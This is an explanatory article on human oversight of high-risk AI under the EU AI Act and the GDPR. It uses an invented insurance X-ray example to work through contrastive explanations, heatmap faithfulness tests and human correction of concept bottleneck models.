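Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. High-risk uses include assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance. The Omnibus package's separate amendments to the AI Act, which the EU adopted in the summer of 2026, postponed these duties. Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*, a Romanian news report on the political deal behind the amendments, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk areas and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as lifts and toys. An insurer could buy a system that satisfies Article 14 and still break Article 22 of the GDPR, for instance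 by letting nobody use the override button.

### What a system must support

Taken together, the guidelines, the AEPD's criteria and the court rulings imply that the insurer's system and procedures need to provide:

- A readable case file. The physician has to see the scan and the medical records, in software that can display them, as well as the 0.73.
- Reasons. The file should show that the fluid estimate drove the refusal, in terms that the physician can check and the insurer can repeat to the applicant.
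- Room for other evidence. The applicant's account and a letter from another doctor must reach the reviewer, even if the network has no input for them.
- Time. The insurer has to match the number of reviewers to the number of cases, and the review has to happen while it can still help.
- Authority. The physician must be free to grant cover without asking the team that runs the network, and without being penalised for disagreeing with it.
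- A way to replace the outcome. Granting cover has to change the decision in the insurer's systems and notify anyone who received the refusal. A note added to the file is not enough.
- A record. The 2018 guidelines expect an organisation to document how far humans are involved and at what stage. After the Uber ruling, the insurer should also be able to show who reviewed a case, what they saw and why they decided as they did.

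Little of this depends on the neural network. The insurer could meet most of these requirements with a network that nobody can alter, because the physician replaces the decision without changing the network's activations. If the physician has only a minute for each case, the insurer could fail them even with a network whose every estimate can be corrected.

### Can a reviewer judge without seeing inside the model?

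None of these rules expressly requires an organisation to show the reviewer a network's weights or activations. The AEPD comes closest by wanting reviewers to know all the factors that affect a decision, including "the data implicit in the model", but it does not explain how they would learn this from a network with millions of weights.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that people can understand and contest a decision without knowing how the model works, as long as they know what would have had to be different for the result to change, as in the letter about the 0.57. The Court of Justice's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is close to this proposal. The proposal is also practical, because few physicians could use a table of weights and the company can keep its trade secrets.

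The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that explanations of an opaque model can misrepresent what it computes, and that high-stakes decisions should use models people can follow directly. She also argues that anyone combining a score with other information needs to know what the score already includes, which applies especially to reviewers. If the physician finds a slightly enlarged heart in the applicant's records and the network has already counted it, treating it as a further reason for refusal would count it twice. If the network missed it, the physician would be wrong to leave it out.

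The case for giving reviewers access to the model's workings is much stronger when they lack independent evidence. The physician can look at the scan and conclude that there is no fluid in the lungs, whatever the network computed. Someone reviewing a fraud flag or a credit score often has nothing comparable, because the predicted event hasn't happened yet or nobody observed it. The flag or score is then most of the evidence, and a reviewer who doesn't know how it was produced can only accept it or guess.

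A reviewer with good evidence about one person may still miss a fault that affects many. In the hospital example, where the network relied on the scanner's marker, a physician who read the scan could reject a wrong score of 0.74 and still think the error was isolated. An engineer could find the cause by swapping the markers on a few stored pictures and running the network again. This test requires permission to run the network on edited pictures, which a case reviewer rarely has, but not access to the weights.

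## How do explanations become interventions?

The usual explanation of a network's image classification is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that counted most. It is normally produced after the decision and doesn't affect it. In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar argue that explanations can do more than justify decisions afterwards, and that explainability "becomes active by being involved in the decision making process".

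### Three questions about a prediction

They treat an explanation as an answer to a question about the predicted class, P. The question can be "Why P?", "What if not P?" or "Why P, rather than Q?", where Q is another class the network has learned.

In the main example, a network correctly identifies a spoonbill, a pink wading bird with a flat beak. The heatmap for "Why spoonbill?" covers the body and head. This doesn't help an ornithologist much, because flamingos have the same colour and body shape. For "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", the heatmap covers the neck, which lacks a flamingo's S-shape. For "Why spoonbill, rather than fox?", it covers the whole bird. The example for "What if not bullmastiff?" is a photograph of a dog and a cat that the network labels "bullmastiff". The heatmap moves from the dog's face to the cat, the evidence that would remain without the dog.

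All three heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, a method that Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, or from a variant of it. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of maps, A_k. Each map records where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. A gradient measures how much one number changes when another changes slightly. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score y_P with respect to each map and averages it over all positions to get a weight, α_k. The heatmap is then

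heatmap = ReLU(Σ α_k A_k)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. For "What if not P?", the method reverses the sign of the gradient. The contrastive version replaces y_P with a loss, J(P, Q), the penalty the network would receive in training if the picture's label were Q:

J(P, Q) = −y_Q + log Σ e^(y_j), summed over all classes j

A toy network with two classes, spoonbill and flamingo, illustrates the effect. It has three maps, each with the value 1 in one part of the picture and 0 elsewhere, and each class score is a weighted sum of the maps. The spoonbill's score is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 and the flamingo's is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so the probability of a spoonbill is 0.95.

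| Part of the picture | Weight for spoonbill | Weight for flamingo | Why spoonbill? | What if not spoonbill? | Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink body | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight neck | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 2.9 |
| White bird in the background | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With two classes, the contrastive weight is 0.95 times the difference between the class weights. The pink body counts equally for both birds, so it cancels out and leaves only the neck.

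The article also defines an explanation probabilistically, as any function that maximises P(T₁ ∪ … ∪ T_K | Y). This is the probability, given a class Y, of the learned features T₁, …, T_K that lead to it. Setting Y to P gives "Why P?", and the other questions come from changing the features or the class. AlRegib and Prabhushankar acknowledge that the definition is hard to apply because a network's features are entangled. It also fits the contrastive case poorly, because they define the contrastive features as those that P and Q share, but in the toy network the shared feature is the one that cancels.

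### Are these interventions?

AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe the contrastive question as an intervention on the label, written do(Y). An intervention in Pearl's sense that forced the output to "flamingo" would leave every feature unchanged, because the output doesn't cause the features. Their method computes how the loss would change if the same picture had a different label. They concede that their explanations are "not interventionist from a causal perspective". The "What if not P?" heatmap also comes from the unaltered photograph, so painting out the dog and running the network again might give a different answer.

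The contrastive question can still reveal a fault worth acting on. AlRegib and Prabhushankar tested a network trained on 14 kinds of traffic sign by asking why a no-right-turn sign was not a stop sign. Most people would mention the missing letters, but the heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, because only the stop sign has a straight edge there. The heatmap doesn't correct the fault, but an engineer who sees it can predict that the network will confuse a stop sign with any new sign of the same shape.

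### A network that uses its own explanations

In a system called introspective learning, explanations do affect the decision. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Introspective Learning*, add a second stage to a trained classifier:

1. The classifier makes a prediction as usual. They call this sensing.
2. A program gives the picture each possible class as its label and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. With ten classes, this amounts to asking "Why P, rather than Q?" for every Q. (Under some approximations, one pass with a label made up entirely of ones gives the same result.)
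3. A small second network, trained on the gradients from the original training pictures, makes the final prediction. They call this reflection.

The gradient for the last layer is the layer's input multiplied by one error term per class. In the toy network, labelling the picture "flamingo" gives error terms of 0.95 for spoonbill and −0.95 for flamingo. The second network therefore receives only a rearrangement of what the first has computed.

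The second stage helps classifiers recognise corrupted photographs. Prabhushankar and AlRegib trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The second stage made almost no difference on ordinary test photographs, where the smallest classifier's accuracy went from 91.02 to 90.93 per cent. On versions of those photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, its accuracy rose from 67.89 to 71.4 per cent. The gain was more than five percentage points for seven kinds of corruption, but small for changes in brightness and contrast, perhaps because the last layer no longer holds such low-level information.

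The second stage also improved calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A network that is 90 per cent confident about each of 100 pictures but gets only 70 right is overconfident by 20 points. On corrupted pictures, the second stage reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 42 per cent. For a classifier that training had already made robust, it barely changed accuracy (from 89.85 to 89.89 per cent) but still reduced the gap by 43 per cent.

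The explanation is active here because its gradients determine the final answer, but no person acts. The paper states that "no external intervention or new information" reaches the second stage. The program compares every class for every picture, so nobody picks the flamingo for comparison, and nobody needs to look at a heatmap. If the insurer added such a stage to its network, its refusals would still be solely automated decisions under Article 22.

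Prabhushankar and AlRegib warn that the second stage will reinforce any bias in the first, and they recommend human intervention between the two stages in sensitive uses. For instance, a person could supply a counterfactual for the network to work from. Their experiments don't include such a person, so they don't test whether one would help.

### Testing an explanation by changing the picture

Researchers intervene in the causal sense when they test heatmaps. They alter the picture according to the heatmap and record the effect on the output. The 2024 slides by AlRegib and Prabhushankar compare three ways of doing this.

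The simplest intervention is to multiply the picture by the heatmap, so that only the highlighted parts remain, and check whether the network still gives the right answer. A method scores higher if the network classifies more of its masked pictures correctly. This favours large heatmaps. A heatmap that highlights the entire picture gets an excellent score because it leaves the picture unchanged, even though it explains nothing.

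Pixel-wise deletion, from the 2018 paper on the RISE method, removes the most important pixel according to the heatmap and runs the network again. It then removes the next pixel, and continues until none are left. If the heatmap is good, the probability of the network's original answer should fall quickly. Suppose a picture has four patches, and the probability of "spoonbill" goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 as they are removed. If we plot probability against the fraction of the picture removed, the area under the curve is 0.24. A worse order might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, with an area of 0.56. Insertion starts with a blank picture and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Deletion roughly tests whether the highlighted pixels are necessary for the answer, and insertion whether they are sufficient.

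Both pixel-wise tests give better scores to heatmaps of scattered dots that mean little to people. RISE makes a heatmap by adding up 6,000 random masks, each weighted by the probability the network gives when that mask covers the picture. The 2025 slides by Prabhushankar and AlRegib compare it with SHAPE, a near copy that weights the inverse of each mask by the change in probability. SHAPE's heatmaps are unreadable but score better than RISE's.

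The third approach removes the parts of an image whose importance falls below a threshold and compresses the rest. Plotting accuracy against compressed file size for several thresholds shows which heatmap preserves the answer in the fewest bits. This test favours recognisable structures over dots, but it can also give high scores to adversarial explanations, which are compact patterns that produce a high probability without the context a person would expect. AlRegib and Prabhushankar conclude that no single strategy is best because each test has a different bias.

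Some complaints about masking tests are really about the network. A 2022 article describes a scan from a COVID patient on which two heatmap methods missed the diseased region. Masking tests still gave one method a better score, which the article presents as a failure of the tests. But the network had reached the right answer from the wrong features, and an accurate heatmap should show those features. A doctor has to look at the heatmap to judge whether the network's reasons are medically sound, because a masking test can't show that.

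### Are the masking tests valid?

A removed pixel still needs some value, and a black square is unusual in a picture, so the probability may fall because of the square rather than what it covers. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this with a classifier for breast MRI scans. When they replaced patches with extreme black values, six explanation methods had deletion areas of 0.346 to 0.358, and removing patches at random gave 0.355. When they instead used attention masking, which excludes a patch from the network's computation without replacing it, random removal gave 0.512, compared with 0.336 for the two best methods.

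They also report that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The evidence for this is weaker for the top two methods, where the ranking matters most. They change places, but their confidence intervals overlap in every setting. The study covers a single classifier, which was right 57 per cent of the time. When the test uses black squares, the methods barely differ from random removal, which is a more serious problem for such tests than the change in ranking.

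Other researchers look for less conspicuous replacements. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses noise computed for each picture. In its tests, an older method did better over roughly the first 20 per cent of pixels, but the paper's own method did better after that and had the better total area. Someone who looks only at the brightest part of a heatmap might therefore prefer the older method, despite its worse total. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) fills gaps with average values in one test and with noisy estimates of the missing pixels in another. Its deletion test removes the least important pixels first, so a larger area is better, whereas in deletion tests a smaller area is usually better.

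Better replacements don't settle which test to use. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures, originally for text, are

sufficiency = s(whole input) − s(selected part only)

comprehensiveness = s(whole input) − s(everything except the selected part)

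where s is the probability of the predicted class. Lower sufficiency scores and higher comprehensiveness scores are better. Suppose the network gives "spoonbill" 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.7 for the beak alone and 0.3 for the neck alone. It gives 0.8 with only the beak hidden and 0.4 with only the neck hidden, because a pink bird without a visible neck could be a flamingo. The beak wins on sufficiency (0.2 against 0.6), and the neck wins on comprehensiveness (0.5 against 0.1).

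Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is wrong. The phrase "faithful to the model" doesn't specify what an explanation claims, so whoever picks a test has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. Comprehensiveness seems to suit the refused insurance applicant better, because the applicant wants to know which finding to remove to reverse the refusal.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that neither deletion nor insertion tests the contrastive question of whether a heatmap distinguishes one class from a similar one. A heatmap that highlights the spoonbill's pink body could score well on both and still be useless to the ornithologist.

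Researchers still use these tests. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies them to a model that answers questions about pictures, and interprets good scores as evidence that the highlighted regions have a stronger causal effect on the model's responses. This is right only in a narrow sense, because the tests measure the effect of swapping those pixels for a particular replacement, which may differ from the effect of removing the object they show.

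### Measuring what the chosen masks leave out

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, so nobody can try every combination. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *VOICE*, propose estimating the uncertainty that the untried interventions leave. They start from a standard decomposition of variance:

V[y] = V[E(y | S)] + E[V(y | S)]

Here y is the network's output and S is the masked picture. The first term measures how much the average output differs from one mask to another. The second measures how much the output varies, on average, when the mask stays the same and the rest of the picture changes.

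Suppose one mask keeps the beak and another, equally likely, keeps the body. With the beak visible, the probability of "spoonbill" is 0.9 or 0.7, depending on what else is in view. With the body visible, it is 0.6 or 0.2. The averages for the two masks are 0.8 and 0.4, and the variance between them is 0.04. The variances within each mask are 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.025, so the total variance is 0.065. Masking tests compare only the averages, so they ignore the 0.025 that comes from what else is in view.

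VOICE estimates this remainder from contrastive heatmaps. It computes one for each class with a probability above 0.00001, then takes the variance across the heatmaps at each pixel. In an image of a bullmastiff, Grad-CAM highlights the dog's face, while the VOICE map highlights the area around it and especially the snout, which other breeds share. VOICE matches the formula only loosely, because it measures variation between heatmaps rather than the variation in the output that the second term measures.

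Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested VOICE on 500 photographs with six networks and four explanation methods. In five of the networks, the explanation and its uncertainty overlapped more when the prediction was wrong. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, a common network, the overlap was 0.39 for correct predictions and 0.52 for wrong ones. In the sixth network, the newer Swin Transformer, two of the four methods showed less overlap for wrong predictions. The researchers attribute this to enlarging a 7-by-7 grid of values to the size of the photograph. When they counted only the brighter parts of the maps, one of these two methods also showed more overlap for wrong predictions. A second measure, meant to capture how widely the uncertainty spreads, was higher for wrong predictions in every combination of network and method.

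These averages don't provide a rule for deciding whether to trust a single prediction. In one of the paper's examples, the overlap rose for an unfamiliar picture that the network classified correctly.

### What a person needs to intervene through an explanation

Grad-CAM and VOICE require access to the network's gradients. RISE requires only its outputs, but thousands of them for each picture. An insurer's engineers could have either kind of access, but the refused applicant normally has neither.

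The person must also be able to name a contrast that the network has learned. An ornithologist can name flamingos as the contrast. The applicant might want to ask "Why heart failure, rather than a badly taken scan?", but a network trained to output only "heart failure" or "no heart failure" has no class for bad scans.

There must also be a way for the explanation to affect the decision. In introspective learning, the second network provides it. Elsewhere, an engineer may retrain the model, or a reviewer with the authority to overrule it may do so. A heatmap alone is not enough. If it shows a physician that the refusal depended on the marker in the corner of the X-ray, the physician knows what went wrong but has nowhere to enter a correction, unless the network also has labelled concepts that a person can change.

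## How can a person correct the concepts a network uses?

A concept bottleneck model is designed to have labelled concepts of this kind. It first estimates a set of concepts, such as "fluid in the lung", and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. The invented X-ray network is a model of this type. When the physician changes the fluid estimate from 0.9 to 0, the second stage recomputes the probability of heart failure, which falls from 0.73 to 0.15.

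The name comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Systems for recognising faces and animals worked in a similar way in 2009, but networks that go straight from picture to answer soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed that the two-stage design could again compete with them on accuracy, and studied what happens when somebody corrects the concepts while the model is in use.

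Like editing the scanner markers, correcting a concept changes the model's computation, not the patient's condition. Correcting a wrong estimate of swelling can make a model's grading of knee arthritis more accurate even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

### Three ways to train the two stages

Training requires examples in which people have labelled the concepts as well as the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

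- In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept values, however well or badly the first stage estimates them.
- In sequential training, the first stage learns to estimate the concepts, and the second stage then learns from those estimates.
- In joint training, both stages learn together by minimising a single sum, (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts). A small λ lets the concept estimates drift away from their labels if that improves the answer.

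The choice between independent and sequential training matters once somebody corrects a concept. Suppose the first stage outputs 0.7 for every patient with fluid in the lung and 0.3 for every patient without, and fluid should add 3 to the score. An independently trained second stage learns a weight of 3, so the uncorrected scores of the two groups differ by only 1.2. A sequentially trained one learns a weight of 7.5, which restores the gap of 3. But if a physician then changes 0.7 to 0, the sequential model's score drops by 5.25, far more than it should, because its second stage learned from values no lower than 0.3. After the same correction, the independent model gives exactly the right score.

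### Knee X-rays and birds

The 2020 experiments used two collections of pictures. One held 36,369 knee X-rays, with a grade for arthritis from 0 to 3 and ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. The other held 11,788 photographs of 200 species of bird, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as "black wings". Before any correction, the errors were:

| Training | Typical error in the knee grade | Birds misidentified |
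|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the knee task. On the bird task, it increased error by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two training methods.

Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert with a program that replaced the model's estimates with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten signs reduced the typical error in the knee grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the other two before any corrections, but did best once all ten signs were corrected.

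Accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to how well a model takes corrections. When Koh and colleagues replaced the second stage of the knee models with a plain weighted sum, accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less. They could not explain why. In a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, replacing the estimates with the truth made the grades slightly worse. (Measuring this responsiveness is a subject of its own, with its own score.)

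For the birds, the program corrected related attributes together, such as everything about wing colour, taking the groups in random order. A large gain required correcting several groups. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic, because the program's corrections contained no errors and were based on the simplification that all birds of a species look alike. The knee labels were closer to real use, since most came from a single radiologist. This suggested that a radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone, but Koh and colleagues said that showing it would take careful studies with people.

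Researchers still use true labels, rather than a person, to correct the concepts. For example, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with each group of concepts corrected using the labels.

### Correcting a concept or overriding the answer

An underwriter who grants cover despite the 0.73 has to know the right answer, whereas a physician who corrects the fluid estimate only has to know about the fluid. The model still takes everything else into account. For example, if the same applicant had a definitely enlarged heart (1.0), the corrected probability would be 0.38 instead of 0.15. Correction therefore suits people who can judge the parts of a case better than the whole, such as the many people who can see that a bird has a white belly but can't name the species.

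Sometimes a network gets every concept right and still gives the wrong answer. Suppose the insurer's second applicant, who does have fluid in the lung and also scores 0.73, has a physician who knows that the fluid comes from kidney disease and that an ultrasound scan found a healthy heart. The network has no concept for kidney disease or ultrasound scans, so the physician has nothing to correct. Changing the fluid estimate to 0 would reverse the refusal, but it would also put a false finding on the applicant's file, so the honest course is to override the answer.

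A poor choice of concepts can severely limit what correction achieves. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model with eight concepts for a well-known set of celebrity photographs got fewer than 38 per cent of its answers right even after a program had corrected all eight. A person who knew the right answer would do better to enter it directly than to correct this model's concepts.

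A person who overrides the network may also be wrong, so handing every case to a human expert may not give the best results. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore builds on learning to defer, a technique in which a system learns whether the model or the expert should make each prediction.

To satisfy data-protection law, the insurer would have to give a physician the authority to grant cover to the applicant with kidney disease, not only the ability to edit concepts.

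### Which concept to check first

A birdwatcher has dozens of estimates to check, compared with the physician's two. Singhi and colleagues report that an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed an average of 13 corrections per photograph to raise its accuracy on the birds from about 68 to 90 per cent. Few people would make that many corrections for one picture, so *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes artificial test data for these models, limits the number of concepts the user can correct in each case.

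One simple rule is to check the estimate closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. For the refused applicant, a person following this rule would check the heart estimate (0.2) rather than the fluid estimate (0.9), but correcting the heart estimate would not reverse the refusal.

Another rule is to check the concept whose true value would change the answer most on average. If we take the fluid estimate at face value, the physician has a 90 per cent chance of finding fluid, which would raise the probability of heart failure by 0.055, and a 10 per cent chance of finding none, which would lower it by 0.577. The average change is 0.9 × 0.055 + 0.1 × 0.577 = 0.107. The same calculation for the heart gives 0.084, so under this rule the physician would check the fluid first. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, point out that such calculations become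 slow when there are many concepts, and that a large change need not be towards the right answer.

In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a set of short decision trees to imitate the second stage, using only yes-or-no concepts. Each case follows one path through each tree, with at most three concepts per path. The system ranks the paths by how unevenly they affect the possible answers and prompts the person to check the concepts on the top few. If a path strongly favours one species over others, a mistake on it is likely to matter.

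Shen and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs and on Koh and colleagues' harder version, where the backgrounds for each species change between training and testing. They again used true labels in place of a person's corrections. On the harder version, correcting seven of the suggested combinations in the tree-based model gave the same accuracy as correcting 30 in a model with a linear second stage. Part of this advantage came from how each model received corrections, because the trees took a plain yes or no. However, the trees' suggestions also worked better than the alternatives when all were tested on the same linear model.

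The news articles and restaurant reviews had no concept labels, so three PhD students in statistics or computer science labelled a small set of misclassified texts. In one four-star review, a diner praised the food and service but found the music a little loud. The model predicted five stars because it relied heavily on the concept "customer expectations", which the review never mentioned. The trees put that concept among the first to check, and a single round of correction fixed the rating, which none of the other methods managed. The experiment did not test how people would use the system to make decisions.

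### When one correction should change others

In the X-ray network, correcting the fluid estimate does not change the heart estimate, although the two conditions are related. Singhi and colleagues argue that ignoring such connections wastes much of the information the person provides. Their method, concept realignment, adds a small network that has learned from the concept labels which concepts tend to occur together. After each correction, this added network re-estimates every concept except those the user has corrected. If it lowered the heart estimate from 0.2 to 0.05, the applicant's probability would be 0.13 instead of 0.15.

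The effect is larger with many related concepts. In simulations with true labels, a model for the birds reached its best accuracy, 93.9 per cent, after about 16 corrections with realignment and about 24 without. On a set of animal photographs, realignment reduced the number of corrections needed to reach 98 per cent from 19 to 12. Singhi and colleagues could add the extra network to a finished model without retraining that model. Realignment worked best when the rule for choosing the next concept also used the updated estimates, because people then didn't have to check concepts the previous correction had already settled.

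Realignment relies on how concepts usually occur together, so it can introduce errors in unusual cases. If an applicant has an enlarged heart but clear lungs, correctly entering that there is no fluid could make a correct estimate about the heart wrong. The physician therefore needs to see which other estimates have changed.

Newer designs build these connections into the model itself. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), corrections spread through a hierarchy of concepts. The test simulated a person's corrections by using true labels to find and suppress concepts the model had wrongly detected. This corrected the answers for 19 per cent more pictures than in an earlier model without the hierarchy.

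### Training a model to expect corrections

Models usually receive no corrections during training, only when people use them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think this is why corrections sometimes make a model's answers worse. They train their own model, IntCEM, with simulated corrections.

It is a concept embedding model, which stores two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". The network computes both lists from the picture and mixes them. If the network's estimate for fluid is 0.9, the mixture is 90 per cent "present" and 10 per cent "absent". When a person corrects the estimate to 0, only the "absent" list remains. Because the lists hold more information than a single number can, these models often do better when the set of concepts is incomplete. The lists can also carry information about the answer that is unrelated to the concept, a problem called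 concept leakage.

In each training step, a program fills in the true values of some concepts at random, and then makes up to six further corrections one at a time. IntCEM learns from its errors before and after these further corrections:

loss = (error before + 1.1^T × error after) / (1 + 1.1^T)

where T is the number of further corrections. After six of them, the later error counts 1.77 times as much as the earlier one, so the model has a strong incentive to make good use of help. It also learns which concept to ask about, by imitating a program that knows the right answer and always picks the correction that raises its probability most.

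Without corrections, IntCEM got about 78 per cent of the birds right, compared with 79 for the ordinary concept embedding model. With corrections, which all used true labels, it did clearly better. On the birds and the celebrity photographs, correcting a random quarter of the concepts improved accuracy by about 10 per cent. After many corrections, IntCEM with randomly chosen concepts corrected beat the ordinary model with the best concept corrected at every step.

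A model trained in this way also responds more strongly to wrong or malicious corrections, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge. Every correction during training is accurate, so the model is not trained to discount wrong ones. A physician who clicks the wrong box would distort IntCEM's prediction more than that of a model that gives corrections less weight.

### Correcting in words

Several recent models let the user make corrections in language, or compare pictures with text. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the second stage of a concept bottleneck model with a large language model. An ordinary concept bottleneck model detects the concepts and produces a shortlist of answers, and the language model receives the concepts as words and chooses from the list. In one example, it mistook a crested auklet, a seabird, for a rhinoceros auklet because the first stage had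 wrongly reported a black eye and a black bill. The user could fix this by typing the right colours, by mentioning a feather that curves forward over the head, or by telling the model to compare all the features instead of relying on one or two. An ordinary bottleneck allows only the first correction, because it has no slot for a new concept and cannot follow instructions.

Even without corrections, the language model raised accuracy from 75.2 to 81.5 per cent on the birds and from 92.3 to 96.4 on animals, though not on blood cells. To test corrections, He and colleagues used true labels where they had them. For other pictures, the "user" was a second language model that was given the right class and could change one concept at a time. Within five changes, Chat-CBM became more accurate than conventional models trained on far more examples. This test favours Chat-CBM, because a user who has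 the answer can choose the hints that lead to it. Chat-CBM is also less predictable than the insurer's formula. Anyone can work out beforehand how a new fluid estimate will change the formula's result, but they can't do the same for a sentence given to a language model.

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, used captions instead of a list of concepts. One model writes several captions for each picture, a program deletes any class names from them, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. The user intervenes by editing a caption. Cagliyan and colleagues simulated this by adding one typical phrase to each caption for the 20 classes with the most errors in each of three collections. Accuracy rose from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent on flowers, from 62.3 to 75.2 on everyday objects and animals, and from 41.7 to 55.5 on birds.

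The phrase always came from the true class, and nobody checked whether it described the particular picture. The gains therefore show that the classifier responds to a strong hint. A person who could describe the flower but didn't know its name might choose a less helpful phrase.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the third design, which scores both the picture and the name of each possible class on the same list of concepts, then picks the class whose scores best match the picture's. A user can edit either set of scores. In one example, the model chose "barbershop" largely because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture contained no sign. Setting the class's score for that concept to zero corrected the answer.

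In a larger test, an automatic object detector replaced the person, and a program moderately raised the score of every concept the detector marked as present. Accuracy rose from 81.74 to 87.06 per cent on ImageNet and from 76.46 to 83.16 per cent on the bird images. The edits corrected 41 per cent of the errors on ImageNet and made fewer than 3 per cent of the correct answers wrong. When the labels were shuffled so that the program raised the wrong concepts, accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet and dropped to 53.54 per cent on the bird images, so the gain depended on the meaning of the concepts.

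For the training pictures, however, the detector had looked only for concepts associated with each picture's true class. If it did the same for the test pictures, its marks revealed part of the answer. Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests how large the effect could be. Deleting every concept that the detector had not looked for raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81.91 to 86.46 per cent, nearly as much as the corrections did. They warn that this deletion is a diagnostic exercise, not a method for real use, and the same caution should apply to the 87.06 per cent reached with the corrections.

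### What correction depends on

Somebody first has to name the concepts and label them in thousands of training examples. This labeling can reduce the amount of training data needed. On the knee X-rays, a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. A language model can list concepts with much less human effort, but such lists often run to hundreds or thousands of entries, too many for a person to search for the one that is wrong.

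The answer must also depend on the named concepts. If a network estimates concepts alongside its answer without using them, correcting them has no effect on the answer. The problem is harder to notice when the answer depends on them only partly. Developers who lack some important concepts may add a direct path from the picture to the answer, and a shadow on the lung can then still count as fluid through that path after the physician has entered 0. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps such a path but includes corrections in training, so that the model still responds to them. Even with many of the bird concepts missing, simulated correction of all the remaining ones brought accuracy above 90 per cent.

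An editing screen has to convert "yes" and "no" into numbers the second stage can handle. The sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues passed on raw scores with no fixed maximum, so no single number meant "certainly present". Koh and colleagues therefore used a value near the top of the range seen in training. Poorly chosen values can lower accuracy. When Shi and colleagues replaced all of a picture's concept scores with the detector's ones and zeros, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 49.4 per cent, partly because the detector had missed many concepts and partly because the second stage had never received such values.

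Finally, the person making the correction has to know the concept's true value. In the original labels for the bird photographs, each label came from a single crowdworker, and some called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues resolved such differences by majority vote within each species. A physician looking at a faint shadow on one applicant's X-ray has no majority to consult, and tests with true labels can't measure how well real people make such corrections.

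## How is responsiveness to correction measured, and what lowers it?

Two networks can be equally accurate and still gain different amounts from the same corrections, as Koh and colleagues found with their knee models. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) define a separate score for this gain, which they call intervenability. It is a model's average prediction loss before a correction minus its average loss afterwards:

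intervenability = E[L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y)], averaged over cases (x, c, y) from D and corrections c′ from π

- D is the population of cases. Each case has an input x, true concept values c and a right answer y.
- ŷ is the model's ordinary prediction, and ŷ′ is its prediction after somebody has replaced the estimated concepts with the values c′.
- π is the intervention strategy, a rule (possibly random) for choosing which concepts to change and what to enter.
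- L is the loss, a penalty for a bad prediction. For probabilities it is usually cross-entropy, −ln of the probability the model gave to the right answer.

The refused insurance applicant does not have heart failure, but the model gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.27, so the loss is 1.313. After the physician corrects the fluid estimate to 0, that probability rises to 0.85 and the loss falls to 0.168, a drop of about 1.15.

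That figure is for one person and one correction. If the physician corrects the heart estimate instead, the gap is 0.21, and picking one of the two findings at random gives an average gap of 0.68. For the second applicant, whose fluid comes from kidney disease, both estimates are already right, so the gap is zero. If these two applicants were the whole population and the physician always entered the true value for fluid, the score would be 0.57. A negative score means corrections make the predictions worse on average.

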